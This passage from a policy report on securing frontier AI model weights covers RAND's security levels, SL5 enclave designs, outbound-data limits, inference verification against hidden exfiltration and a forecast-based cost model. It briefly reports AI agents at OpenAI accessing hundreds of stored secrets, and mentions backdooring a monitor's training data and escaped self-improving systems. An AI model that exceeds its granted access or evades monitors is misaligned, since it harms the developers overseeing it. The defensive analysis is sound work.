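| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs, best-effort encryption, regular software updates | Not specified |
| SL2 | Lone professionals and opportunists | Weights kept only on servers, managed encryption keys, monitoring of copies | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by more than one person | 2 |
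| SL4 | Standard state operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption while the model runs | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, formally verified hardware, supervised access for everyone | 8 |

### SL1 to SL3

A company meets much of SL1 just by using modern cloud services and turning on their stricter settings. RAND advises against home-made security tools at this stage because they are more likely to add vulnerabilities than to remove them.

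SL2 mostly requires ordinary good practice, applied everywhere. Staff log in with physical security keys, outside experts review the defences, and the company pays people who report flaws. But SL2 doesn't cover insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at this level.

SL3 is designed for an attacker who already has an advantage the developer didn't expect, such as an employee's access, an unreported software flaw or a better understanding of the system than its builders have. The developer's main defense is to leave fewer things to attack. It gives fewer people access to the weights, and those people work through a narrow software interface that makes copying difficult. This is practical because most work with a model doesn't require anyone to read the full files. SL3 also adds decoys that reveal intruders, searches of the premises for hidden devices, and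 checks on suppliers, including air conditioning suppliers.

The independent layers protect the model if one defence fails. If an attacker has a 20% chance of getting through each layer, two layers reduce the chance to 4%, four to 0.16% and eight to about 0.0003%. Real layers are rarely this independent. Two may rely on the same administrator, so an attacker who bribes that person gets through both.

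In August 2026, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* turned the SL3 outline into 262 specific controls, which address 31 attack methods that criminals or insiders could feasibly use. RAND adapted the controls from SP 800-53, a catalogue published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so a company that already follows the catalogue has less to learn. RAND designed the controls so that a developer could introduce them step by step within six to twelve months. This timeline is a design goal rather than a measurement of how long any company took, and a developer with gaps in its SL2 measures would probably need longer.

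General security standards miss some of what an AI company needs. For example, FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* reports that existing standards don't sufficiently cover who may access checkpoints, the portable copies of a model that a developer saves during a long training run in case something goes wrong. Monitoring tools that work in an ordinary office may also be unable to keep up with the volume of data in an AI data centre. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, found no security standard written specifically for AI data centres and recommended developing one in phases. That work has begun. The July workshop agenda from NIST (2026) lists talks on RAND's SL3 standard, a proposed SL5 standard and a government framework for AI data centres.

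### SL4

States may know of many unreported software flaws, so at SL4 a developer can no longer rely on software or general-purpose hardware for the most critical protections and has to build them into specialised hardware. For example, an attacker could exploit a flaw in a program that limits how much data leaves the weight storage, but a hardware limit should hold even if the attacker controls every computer behind it.

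SL4 also calls for confidential computing, in which a processor decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the machine's administrators can't read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, but in mid-2024 the technology wasn't ready for everyday use. It was still unfinished in March 2026, when *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reported that Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips depended on a separate processor to isolate their memory and verify their code. Chip makers also didn't claim to protect against physical attacks on the hardware.

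Other SL4 measures change how the company works. The developer bans unauthorised devices, vets its investors, occasionally tests its employees' integrity and gives its security team the authority to refuse compromises when other departments object. It also needs people who have dealt with intelligence agencies before. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience significantly more than the levels below it.

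The experts broadly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about whether the higher levels would work. Some thought SL3 was already enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The levels are therefore informed guesses about what would stop an attacker, and the guesses are less reliable for the higher levels.

### SL5

In 2024 RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. The outline of SL5 includes strict limits on which companies may supply hardware or software, protection for executives and anyone who handles sensitive material, and rules that stop even approved staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room. Engineers may not connect an outside device to repair an important system that breaks.

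The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to turn this outline into a standard. It brings together security engineers from leading AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. Its first draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, covers only the measures a company must plan years in advance.

In their design, everything runs on a network with no outside connections. The network contains smaller "weight enclaves", which hold the only systems that can access the weights directly. Researchers can experiment fairly freely in the outer network, but code has to pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature before it runs in an enclave. Each enclave sits in a single building and has a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Data that would exceed the limit has to travel on encrypted drives.

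The design suits a company that uses its best model mainly for its own research, which is the use Thiergart and colleagues have in mind. It doesn't suit a model on sale to the public, which has to run on servers that customers can reach over the internet. RAND's outline also exempts weights in production use from complete isolation, and says that serving customers at SL5 requires hardware that has yet to be developed. This matters for the five-step scenario because a model that passes its safety tests usually goes on sale, and a thief can then target the copies that serve customers instead of the one in the isolated network. Until the new hardware exists, SL4 is probably the highest level a developer can reach for a model it sells.

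### Buildings, chips and people

The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Once the preparations are complete, a company should be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. In *Security*, a talk in May 2025, Thiergart (2025) gave the aim as three years, "ideally shorter", so the target date has changed little. MATS, a research training programme where she is a mentor, says her team is building mock SL5 data centres with leading AI companies. These dates are goals set by people working to make SL5 happen. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, the talk that cited the F-35 thefts, estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development.

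The time needed to build SL4 is harder to estimate. SL4 needs some of the same special hardware and data centre changes as SL5, but not a completely isolated network or construction on SL5's scale. A lead time of more than one year but less than SL5's three to five years seems reasonable, though this is an inference from the measures involved, not a published estimate.

Three parts of SL5 are especially hard to speed up:

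- **Buildings.** The rooms that hold the weights must meet standards that American intelligence agencies use for their own secure facilities. Walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier, normally without windows, and shielding keeps radio signals from leaking out. Much of this has to go in during construction. A company that has just finished an ordinary data centre may have to build another one.
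- **Chips.** AI chips need built-in keys that prove their identity, control over their own memory, encrypted links to other chips and protection against tampering. Manufacturers take years to develop such features, and a customer can influence a chip only while its maker is still designing it.
- **People.** Only staff at the highest of five clearance levels may enter the secure rooms without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. The company has to interview these people and their references and then keep monitoring them. It can't simply run the checks that a government runs, and Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that private vetting can ever be good enough.

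Doing this work in parallel saves a lot of time. As an illustration, if the chips take three years, the building two and the vetting one, a company that starts all three together is ready in three years instead of six. Extra money would help hire builders and investigators, but it can't add a feature to a chip that the manufacturer has already designed.

The six-month activation time therefore applies only to a company that has already spent years preparing. That company has to pay for special buildings and a vetted workforce before it knows whether it will need them, which is hard to justify to investors. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed that the US government share the work through a national programme, and the think tank IFP wanted the White House to coordinate it over two to three years.

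### Limits on outgoing data

Weights have one great advantage for a defender, which is their size. Nobody can memorise a terabyte or pass it on in a conversation. If the developer limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored, a thief inside the network needs at least this long to send them out:

time = size of the weights / permitted rate

One terabyte is 1,000 gigabytes, so at a permitted rate of 1 gigabyte an hour the theft takes 1,000 hours, or about 42 days.

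| Permitted rate | 1 terabyte of weights | 2 terabytes of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabytes an hour | 10 hours | 20 hours |
| 10 gigabytes an hour | 4 days | 8 days |
| 1 gigabyte an hour | 42 days | 83 days |
| 0.1 gigabytes an hour | 14 months | 27 months |

Compressing the weights shortens all of these times.

The times also assume that the thief uses the whole allowance. That would crowd out legitimate traffic and ought to attract attention, so a careful thief would use less and take longer. But the delay only helps if someone is monitoring usage. METR, for example, took three weeks, half of the 42 days, to notice the heavy use of its stolen key.

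A limit on how fast data can be sent out has to cover all copies of the weights together. If ten sites hold the same weights and each can send 1 gigabyte an hour, a thief with access to all ten can take a different tenth from each and finish in about four days. The limit also doesn't stop someone from walking out with a drive, so the higher levels also require guards and searches.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them an extremely useful defence with little effect on legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. The answer must depend partly on what the model is for. Plain text is roughly four bytes per token, so a limit of 1 gigabyte an hour allows about 250 million tokens in that time, which is plenty for a research team. A large commercial service may send out hundreds of gigabytes a day, and the same limit would allow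 it only 24.

### Checking what the model sends out

A busy service therefore needs another way to stop attackers from smuggling weights out in its answers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who has taken over a server running the model and hides pieces of the weights in the replies. A filter that searches for strange text won't catch this, because a skilled attacker can make the replies read normally.

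Their method uses the way a language model writes. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one using a random number generated from a starting value, the seed. Someone who knows the model, the prompt and the seed can repeat the process and should get almost the same text. The check works like this:

1. The service saves the prompt, the seed and the reply.
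2. A separate, trusted server runs the same model on them.
3. For each token in the reply, it estimates how likely an honest run would have been to pick that token.
4. It flags replies with tokens that an honest run would be very unlikely to have picked.

Small numerical differences between machines mean that honest runs don't always match, so an attacker can hide a little data in the mismatches. To hide more, the attacker has to change tokens in ways that the check can detect. Checking a reply is also typically three to ten times faster than generating it, because the trusted server can process the finished reply in parallel.

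Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, an attacker could hide information in less than 0.5% of the outgoing data without being detected. If a service sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, the attacker can take less than 5 gigabytes a day, so stealing a 1-terabyte model takes more than 200 days instead of one. If open-weight models match the stolen one within four to seven months, it may lose much of its value before the theft is complete.

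Combining the check with a limit on traffic would give much more protection. If the limit were 24 gigabytes a day, 0.5% of that would be 0.12 gigabytes, and the same theft would take almost 23 years. This assumes the result holds for models far larger than any in the experiment, which someone would have to test.

The method also assumes that the attacker doesn't control the server that checks the replies, though they may control the servers that write them. The check covers only data hidden in replies, so a thief could still steal the weights from a forgotten backup. It also can't catch a model that gives away its own weights as part of its normal behaviour, because an honest rerun would produce the same text. The false-alarm rate is unclear. Rinberg and colleagues give it as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another, and at the higher rate a security team would have a hundred times as many false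 alarms to investigate.

### Sealed hardware for weights

Banks and other organisations keep their most important cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, sealed devices that use a key without revealing it. In 2024 RAND recommended developing something similar for AI models. The module would receive encrypted weights, decrypt them internally, accept prompts and send back only replies. Even an attacker with full control of the surrounding computers couldn't read the weights.

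In July 2026 this was still a proposal. *AI Security Priorities*, a paper by more than 20 leaders and experts, ranked a tamper-proof weight module eighth in importance among the areas it considered, four places below confidential computing. Some of the contributors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI companies. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit from several of the recommendations, but doesn't name the module as one of them.

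A module for weights would be much harder to build than one for keys. A key fits in a few bytes, but the weights of a model with a trillion parameters would fill the memory of about 25 H100 chips, so the module would have to seal in many chips and the links between them. The developer would also have to trust the manufacturer and its suppliers, because a flaw or a deliberate back door in the module would affect every copy. The module would also have to send out replies, which the developer would still need to limit or check.

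### Protecting techniques as well as weights

A thief who also steals the developer's methods can get more out of the weights. A stolen training technique that gives a 3x gain shortens the crossing time as much as a 3x elicitation gap does, from 15.5 months to 6 in the earlier example. A developer can anticipate this by testing the model with its own secret techniques. Anthropic's 2024 promise covered only "widely accessible" enhancements, so it left such techniques out.

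Techniques are also valuable without the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, which is equivalent to nearly tripling the available computing each year. Like MIRI's figure, this estimate includes methods that only help with training new models.

Techniques are harder to guard than weights. A few lines of code or a short conversation can be enough to pass one on. A limit on transfer speed that makes a terabyte of weights take 42 days to copy out would let a 10-kilobyte description of a technique through in a fraction of a second. Techniques are also spread across documents, laptops, chat messages and the memories of everyone who worked on them.

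Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 ways to steal techniques, compared with the 38 RAND had listed for stealing weights. The experts they consulted thought many of those that rely on people were highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. For example, an employee might accidentally give away a secret in a conference talk or over a drink.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which correspond to the same attacker classes as SL1 to SL5. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the work so that few people know a complete technique. ISL1 and ISL2 mostly extend common practice. ISL3 adds formal classification of information, separate network zones and a programme to detect insider threats. At ISL4 and ISL5, a company may have to use isolated facilities and restrict its researchers' travel, remote work and communication.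 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that some of this could require years of preparation and government support.

A company doesn't have to protect its weights and its techniques to the same degree. It might choose level 4 for the weights and level 2 for the techniques if it thinks thieves mainly want the weights. This is a sensible saving if the techniques would soon become public anyway, but less sensible if a secret technique could push a stolen model over the threshold.

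### The cost to research

Much of the burden of strong security is lost research time. Under the SL5 draft, a researcher who wants to examine the inside of a model has to write code outside the enclave, wait for it to be tested and signed, and repeat the process after every mistake, instead of working interactively inside the enclave. If an experiment takes an hour and approval takes a day, someone who used to try several ideas a day can now try only one. Safety work on the model also suffers, because much of it needs direct access to the weights.

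The enclave limit could make training across several sites impractical, because data centres that train one model together have to exchange large amounts of data, which would have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some forms of training might manage with one exchange a day, but they call this speculative. They also ask whether any long-distance connection, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers, can be safe from a state. If it can, a company could perhaps avoid the drives.

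The draft also makes it slower to bring in outside data, because a company must hold everything from the internet in a separate area and screen it for hidden attacks on its models. Thiergart and colleagues admit that today's screening isn't good enough to stop a sophisticated attacker, so the company would accept the delay now for protection that depends partly on future research.

Opinions differ most on how many people should be able to access the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. A good interface makes the choice easier, because it lets hundreds of people use a model while only a few can reach the files. RAND also found that the most controversial measures were those that would most harm productivity and company culture, and the experts disagreed about the size of both the harms and the benefits.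 A rival with weaker security can work faster, which gives every company a reason to delay stronger security.

### Where the companies are now

Nobody outside the AI companies can say with confidence which level they have reached. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts most of them at SL2 to SL3, but this is an informal estimate and may be out of date. RAND said in 2024 that SL5, the top level, was not yet possible, so no company could have reached it by then. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought most leading developers might already have the basic protections for techniques at ISL1 and ISL2, and could probably start on ISL3.

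The incidents of 2026 are consistent with an estimate somewhere below full SL3, at least at OpenAI. SL3 should withstand a malicious insider, but in July the company's own AI agents got into its systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets. This doesn't prove the estimate, because the secrets weren't model weights, and a company may guard its weights much better than the rest of its network.

Giving a whole company a single level can also be misleading, because it may protect different copies of the weights to different standards. RAND distinguishes between weights in training, in research, in internal use, in public deployment and on another organisation's premises. If the best-guarded copy is at SL3 and a partner keeps another at SL2, a criminal syndicate will try the partner first.

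## Setting the security level from a capability forecast

RAND's security levels match defences to kinds of thieves, but they don't determine which level a model needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their framework for protecting techniques "conditional rather than prescriptive" because each developer has to decide what is worth protecting.

Most safety policies set the security level by what a model can do today, which we call the current-capability rule. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the reasoning: strong security is often costly and slows development, so a developer tests for dangerous capabilities and adds strong security once a model has them. The forecast rule instead sets the level by what a stolen copy could do while it would still add harm.

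The current-capability rule has a political advantage. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, points out that people who think dangerous AI is far off have no reason to oppose it, because it requires nothing if they are right. Painter, METR's policy director, has also seen companies hire security staff under such policies, because managers realise that weak security could one day delay their next model. The forecast rule gives up some of this advantage, because a developer may spend money on a danger that never appears.

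### The expected loss from one month

Suppose a developer keeps a model at security level *s* for one month. The expected loss from that month is

*L*(*s*) = sum over all thieves of *p*(*s*) × *H*

Here *p*(*s*) is the chance that a particular thief steals the model that month, and *H* is the total harm that thief would then do during the copy's harmful window. The window runs from the day the copy becomes dangerous to the day an open model catches up. If the thief does harm *h* in each month of a window lasting *W* months, *H* = *h* × *W*.

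A stolen model can cause harm many months after the theft, but the current-capability rule counts only the harm it could do when stolen. For a model below the danger threshold, that harm is zero, so the expected loss under this rule is zero even if theft is almost certain.

The forecast rule also gives zero if open models become dangerous before the stolen copy does, because *W* is then zero. It can therefore be more lenient than the current-capability rule, which requires strong security for any model above the threshold, even if an open model can already do the same damage.

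The expected loss also depends on when the model is stolen. In the earlier example of a model 6x below the threshold, with later methods improving it 10x a year, the copy becomes dangerous after about nine months and open models catch up at about twelve. A thief who steals it at any time in the first nine months gets the full window of 2.6 months, while one who steals it in the twelfth month gets almost none of it. The expected loss is therefore highest in the first nine months, when the current-capability rule puts it at zero.

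A developer should raise the level from *s* to the next one up when

*L*(*s*) − *L*(*s* + 1) > the extra monthly cost

A security level costs money and slows research. Its only benefit is the reduction in expected loss, so a level that doesn't stop a certain thief has no value against that thief, however dangerous the model is.

### A state, a criminal group and two sizes of harm

All the numbers in this example are invented. The chance of theft is especially hard to estimate because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed case from which to calculate a base rate.

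| Chance of theft in one month | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | 2% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| State | 3% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

Moving from SL2 to SL3 costs $4 million a month, and moving from SL3 to SL4 costs another $50 million. A thief does either $100 million (low harm) or $5 billion (high harm) of damage a month during the window. Over a window of 2.6 months, that comes to $260 million or $13 billion.

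As an example of how the table below works, suppose a criminal group would do high harm. SL3 lowers the group's chance of stealing the model by 1.5 percentage points, which saves 1.5% of $13 billion, or $195 million. If the state would do low harm, SL3 saves another 0.5% of $260 million, or $1.3 million.

| Harm by each thief | Monthly saving from SL3 over SL2 | Monthly saving from SL4 over SL3 |
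|---|---|---|
| Both low | $5 million | $6 million |
| Criminal high, state low | $196 million | $57 million |
| Criminal low, state high | $69 million | $261 million |
| Both high | $260 million | $312 million |
| Extra monthly cost | $4 million | $50 million |

SL3 is worth its cost in every row. SL4 is not worth its cost if neither the criminal group nor the state would do much harm. It is barely worth it if only the criminal group would do great harm, because SL3 already stops most criminals. It is clearly worth it if the state would do great harm.

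That last answer holds even if SL4 works less well than the example assumes. RAND's experts disagreed about how well the higher levels would work against states. With a harmful state and a fairly harmless criminal group, SL4 would save $66 million a month even if it lowered the state's chance of stealing the model only from 2.5% to 2%.

The savings depend most on the length of the window. If later methods improve the model only 4x a year, the window is empty and every saving in the table is zero.

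A developer that can't tell whether the figure is 4x or 10x has to average the losses over the whole range of its forecast instead of using a value in between. At about 6.3x, midway between the two on a multiplicative scale, the window is little more than a week. SL4 then saves only $34 million a month even if both thieves would do high harm, which is less than it costs. But if 4x and 10x are equally likely, the window is either zero or 2.6 months, so it averages 1.3 months and SL4 saves $156 million a month. This average is higher than the window at 6.3x because a window can't be shorter than zero, so the slow case doesn't offset the fast one.

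The answer also depends on whose losses count. A developer that counts only its own losses could follow the forecast rule carefully and still choose too low a level, because Nevo argues that companies suffer only a fraction of the potential harm when someone compromises their systems. If the developer counts a tenth of the harm in the bottom row of savings, SL4 saves it $31 million a month and costs $50 million, so it would turn down a measure that saves $312 million a month in total.

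The formula counts only theft, so it leaves out the benefit of protecting models from sabotage. According to *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sabotaging a reasonably well-protected model would be much easier than stealing it. An attacker might, for example, plant a back door in the data used to train the system that monitors the model. Some of the defences that prevent theft would also make this harder.

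### When to start building

The monthly comparison assumes that the developer can have the new level this month. In practice, SL3 takes six to twelve months if RAND's design goal is realistic, and the higher levels take longer. By the time a test shows that a model needs SL4, it's too late to build SL4 for that model. The developer has to decide for its next model, using this calculation:

start date = forecast crossing date − lead time

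The crossing date here is the first day the developer will hold weights that justify the higher security level. Under the forecast rule, this date comes before the model is dangerous, and it may come before training ends, because a thief can steal a checkpoint.

Suppose the developer's median forecast is that capability will cross the threshold in 8 months, with a 10% chance that it does so within 4. If the new security level takes 12 months to build, the developer should have started 4 months ago to be ready by the median date, and 8 months ago to be ready by the earlier one. If it starts today, the weights will be underprotected for 4 months on the median forecast.

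The monthly comparison can also help the developer choose between these dates. Having the higher level in a given month is worthwhile if

chance that the crossing has already happened × monthly saving > extra monthly cost

A security level should be ready when that chance reaches a threshold equal to the level's cost divided by the saving. If both thieves would do high harm, the threshold for SL4 is 50 / 312, or 16%, so the developer should have SL4 soon after the cautious date. If only the criminal group would do high harm, the threshold rises to 50 / 57, or about 87%, and the developer can wait until well after the median date. The threshold for SL3 when both thieves would do high harm is under 2%, so the developer should have SL3 long before it expects to need it.

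In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) likewise use capability thresholds as deadlines for preparation rather than triggers for action. They say most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. One of their thresholds, which came out of a workshop with 20 participants, fits the forecast rule well because it depends on what a system could become. A system crosses it if AI agents could rapidly improve to catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year, with help from only a few people with ordinary technical skills.

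Clymer and colleagues' reason is that a leaked system can keep improving. They compare systems that escape on their own to time bombs that might become extremely dangerous only after months or years. But the definition allows up to 100 times as much computing power as leading developers use for training, which no criminal group has and few states could assemble. Clymer and colleagues also call such rapid improvement speculative and say it may never happen.

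### How the speed of progress moves the date

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* says that AI capabilities are doubling every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. Suppose SL4 becomes worthwhile after two more doublings on the developer's chosen scale, such as the length of task a model can complete. The table gives the start date for different lead times at both of these rates and at a faster rate of one doubling every four months.

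| Doubling time | Crossing | Start, if building takes 12 months | If 24 months | If 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | In 8 months | 4 months ago | 16 months ago | 28 months ago |
| 5 months | In 10 months | 2 months ago | 14 months ago | 26 months ago |
| 7 months | In 14 months | In 2 months | 10 months ago | 22 months ago |

Whether the developer is already late depends on the doubling time if the lead time is 12 months, but with a lead time of 24 or 36 months it is late at any of these rates, so there is little point in arguing about the exact rate. A developer that starts a three-year project today will finish in time only if the crossing is at least nine doublings away at the fastest rate, or a little over five at the slowest.

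This is one reason to start early on secure buildings and special chips, as Thiergart and colleagues urge. RAND had already written in 2024 that if AI improved rapidly over the next few years, sufficient security would require investments "starting today".

Forecasters disagree by much more than the six months between 8 and 14 months. Thiergart and colleagues call a company close to automating its own AI research a primary use case for SL5. They cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor without human help. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* gives a probability of at most 70% that AI companies will have at least 10,000 automated researchers before 2035. Companies that sell AI also have commercial reasons to predict rapid progress.

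*Closing the AI Security Gap* calls it plausible that within six to twelve months a model will make a jump in biology like the one Claude Mythos Preview made in hacking. It puts the leading companies' security at about SL3. If SL4 takes more than a year to build, a company that starts now would probably finish after such a jump. The developer needs a numerical probability, because "plausible" could mean 10% or 50%, and in the example with two harmful thieves, SL4 should be ready once the chance reaches 16%.

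Forecasting capability and security together makes any gap between them easier to see. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) does this for the scenario *AI 2027*, estimating both the security levels of leading American and Chinese projects and AI's ability to hack. It forecasts security for weights and for techniques separately, which makes sense because a company can be much better at protecting one than the other.

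### A level has to last until the next one

Developers usually set security in steps, so one level has to protect every model between two capability thresholds. The most capable of these models has the smallest buffer before the next threshold. A stolen copy of it could cross that threshold within a few months, as in the earlier example of a model with a 1.5x buffer. The developer may have chosen this security level for a much weaker model at the bottom of the step.

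One solution is to set each security level for the strongest model it will have to protect, allowing for capabilities that later methods could add. This means paying for more security than the weaker models need. Adding thresholds between the existing ones would reduce the waste, but each needs its own tests, and security levels such as SL3 and SL4 are hard to split into smaller steps.

The same problem arises when one threshold covers several dangers. Security against criminals might be enough for a model that could help amateurs make a weapon, since a state doesn't need that help. But if the same model can also greatly speed up AI research, a state has a strong reason to steal it. The developer should calculate the required security level for each danger and adopt the highest.

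### Why extreme security is hard to promise

Painter describes several problems with committing in advance to security that would stop a state attacker. One is that some frontier companies have fewer than 30 employees. Painter recalls someone saying that meeting the requirements might mean stopping all other work and moving the whole team onto security.

The security cost in the formula is far more than a small company can easily afford, but the harm from a stolen model doesn't depend on the size of the company that trained it. If the expected harm is large enough, a small company shouldn't hold the weights itself. It could keep them in a shared facility if someone builds one. IFP recommends that US government bodies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility.

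A second problem is that tests are losing their ability to show that a model isn't dangerous. METR spent months devising AI research tasks that took human experts eight hours, and in early 2025 Painter reported that models already did about as well as the humans had after two hours. Once a model passes every test people can devise, its developer can't use a failed test as evidence of safety. Painter suggests other triggers, such as how much a company uses AI in its own research or reports of incidents.

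Uninformative tests are a more serious problem for the current-capability rule than for the forecast rule. A developer following the forecast rule needs only a probability that the model has crossed the threshold, and can raise that probability when its tests become uninformative. However, outsiders have a harder time enforcing a promise to act at a given probability, because they can't easily check the estimate.

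Painter also expects developers to feel pressure to break their promises when a rival crosses a threshold first. METR's original proposal allowed a developer in this position to continue if it thought stopping would make matters worse, but it would have to tell the authorities that the overall risk was intolerable and call on the state to intervene. Painter wants companies to admit openly when they are no longer managing the risk, because the public and the government might then impose the limits on everyone.

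Some developers already state this condition openly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one that recommends SL4 for models able to automate AI research but says the whole field must adopt it. Stating the condition is honest, but the promise protects nobody until rivals make the same one.

### Forecasts that are wrong or convenient

Goemans and colleagues think developers can't yet base safety decisions mainly on forecasts. But waiting until a test finds a dangerous capability also relies on an assumption about the future, so a developer has to compare the downsides of raising security too early with those of raising it too late.

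Having SL4 a year too early costs $600 million. If both thieves would do high harm, having it a year too late saves that $600 million but causes about $3.7 billion of expected harm, a net loss of about $3.1 billion, so the developer should lean towards being early. If only the criminal group would do high harm, being a year late costs a net $86 million or so, much less than being a year early, so an uncertain forecast is not always a reason to adopt SL4 early.

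Bias in a forecast is harder to deal with than honest error. A company that wants to avoid the expense of stronger security can assume slow progress, a long time before a stolen model becomes dangerous, or strong open models, and each assumption may look reasonable on its own. Companies that sell security have the opposite incentive.

Publishing the forecast before training would help, because outsiders could later compare it with what happened. The company should also decide, before seeing the forecast, what probability will trigger the security work. Otherwise its managers can find a reason why a 20% chance isn't high enough. Painter worries that nobody outside the companies reads their safety evaluations closely enough to catch bad arguments, and forecasts would need that kind of close reading too.

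A stricter safeguard is to let forecasts raise security but not lower it. A developer could then cite existing open models as a reason to lower security, but not models it expects to be released. This gives up some of the forecast rule's expected savings, but it removes the assumption a company could most easily abuse.

Developers can also update a forecast between tests. Goemans and colleagues suggest watching public code, research papers and AI agent leaderboards for new ways to make models more capable. A developer that sees an important new method can shorten its estimate of the crossing time without waiting for the next scheduled evaluation.

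### Security that slows research

*Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that many people in AI underestimate how much strict security would slow them down. Researchers would have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with and would see fewer results from other teams. They might also be unable to use the newest models as assistants, which will matter more as those models approach the researchers' own ability. Safety research could suffer most because it depends on wide access to the newest models.

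Nevo proposes preparing strong security without turning it on. Tools that are ready but not in use don't slow anyone down, so the developer bears the daily inconvenience only when it needs the protection. This suits the forecast rule, because the developer can start the slow parts on a cautious date and leave the disruptive parts until the forecast is firmer. For SL5, the final step should take six months, so a company whose median forecast puts the crossing eight months away would still have two months to decide whether to start it.

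Preparation is still expensive. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 facilities to require tens of billions of dollars, and their builders would spend most of it before anyone turned the security on. Staff also need practice. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* warns that if a security team introduced a finished SL5 system without warning, the system would collapse under requests from staff who couldn't do their work. Regular trial periods under the stricter rules would reveal many of these problems early enough to fix them.

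Partial security can be worth having even if it wouldn't stop the most capable states. The same post points out that these states don't want terrorists to have a dangerous model either, and would probably try to keep a stolen copy to themselves. In the example, SL3 does little to stop the state from stealing the model but prevents three-quarters of criminal thefts, and its benefits outweigh its costs in every row.

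*Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* raises a different objection. If a rival state can easily steal the most advanced model, developing it first gives only a brief lead. Better security makes the lead last longer, so both states have more reason to race. The post presents this as a plausible effect and doesn't claim that security does more harm than good. Better security also has an opposite effect, because a developer that expects its model to stay secure can use some of its lead to work on safety. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and neither has much bearing on theft by criminals who want to sell the weights.

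### Fewer copies, deleted checkpoints and delayed training

A developer can also reduce the expected loss without moving to a new security level, for example by removing less protected copies. Suppose it keeps one copy of its weights at SL3 and a partner holds another at SL2. At the theft rates in the example, the chance that a thief gets at least one copy is about 8% a month. Raising the developer's own copy to SL4 would lower this to 5.6% and cost $50 million a month. Taking back the partner's copy would lower it to 3% and cost only the value of the partnership.

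The risk of theft depends on how many separately protected places hold the model, not on how many copies there are. Keeping ten copies behind one set of defences makes theft hardly any easier than keeping one, because a thief who gets in needs only one copy. But a thief can avoid those defences entirely by stealing a forgotten copy from a researcher's test server.

The forecast rule also helps a developer decide which checkpoints are most important to delete. Deleting an old checkpoint achieves little if open models have already overtaken it, because its harmful window is empty. Deletion does the most good for checkpoints from late in the latest training run, which may be almost as capable as the finished model, and for versions that don't refuse harmful requests, which save a thief some work. This only helps if the developer also deletes the backups, and the developer can then no longer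 restart training from those checkpoints or use them to study how the model acquired an ability. As a compromise, the developer can keep one encrypted copy offline, so that a thief needs both physical access and the key.

A developer can also delay training so that the dangerous weights don't exist until the security is ready. METR recommends forecasting a model's capabilities and not developing the model if the company's safeguards wouldn't be adequate for them. In the start-date example, delaying the next model by four months would close the gap under the median forecast, and delaying it by eight months would close the gap under the cautious forecast.

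A delay also shortens the harmful window if rivals keep working, because the stolen copy becomes dangerous later while open models still become dangerous on the original date. In the 6x example with a 10x yearly gain, a delay of 2.6 months would close the window. This assumes that open developers' progress doesn't depend on this company's model.

Delaying training requires little security spending but can cost the developer a great deal in lost sales. It may also achieve less than the developer hopes, because a thief can steal a rival's model instead. A short delay near the end of construction is easier to justify than an open-ended one, because each month of delay then removes a known month of exposure.

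A developer may discover only after training that a model is more dangerous than forecast. It can then stop using the model and keep the encrypted weights offline until stronger security is ready. Nevo proposes that the government's first secure test facilities could also take in such models in an emergency. These facilities could run a finished model but not train one. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) gives a design for SL5 data centres of this kind, in which special hardware lets data pass in only one direction.

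## What companies and laws tie model security to

A developer following the forecast rule would strengthen its security early, based on what a thief could later do with a copy of the model. We can compare a real policy with this rule by asking what triggers stronger security, whether the trigger depends on present or forecast capability, which attackers the developer tries to stop, and who checks. Anthropic's policy deserves the most attention because the company has rewritten it several times and published its reasons.

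### Anthropic's promise to secure models before training them

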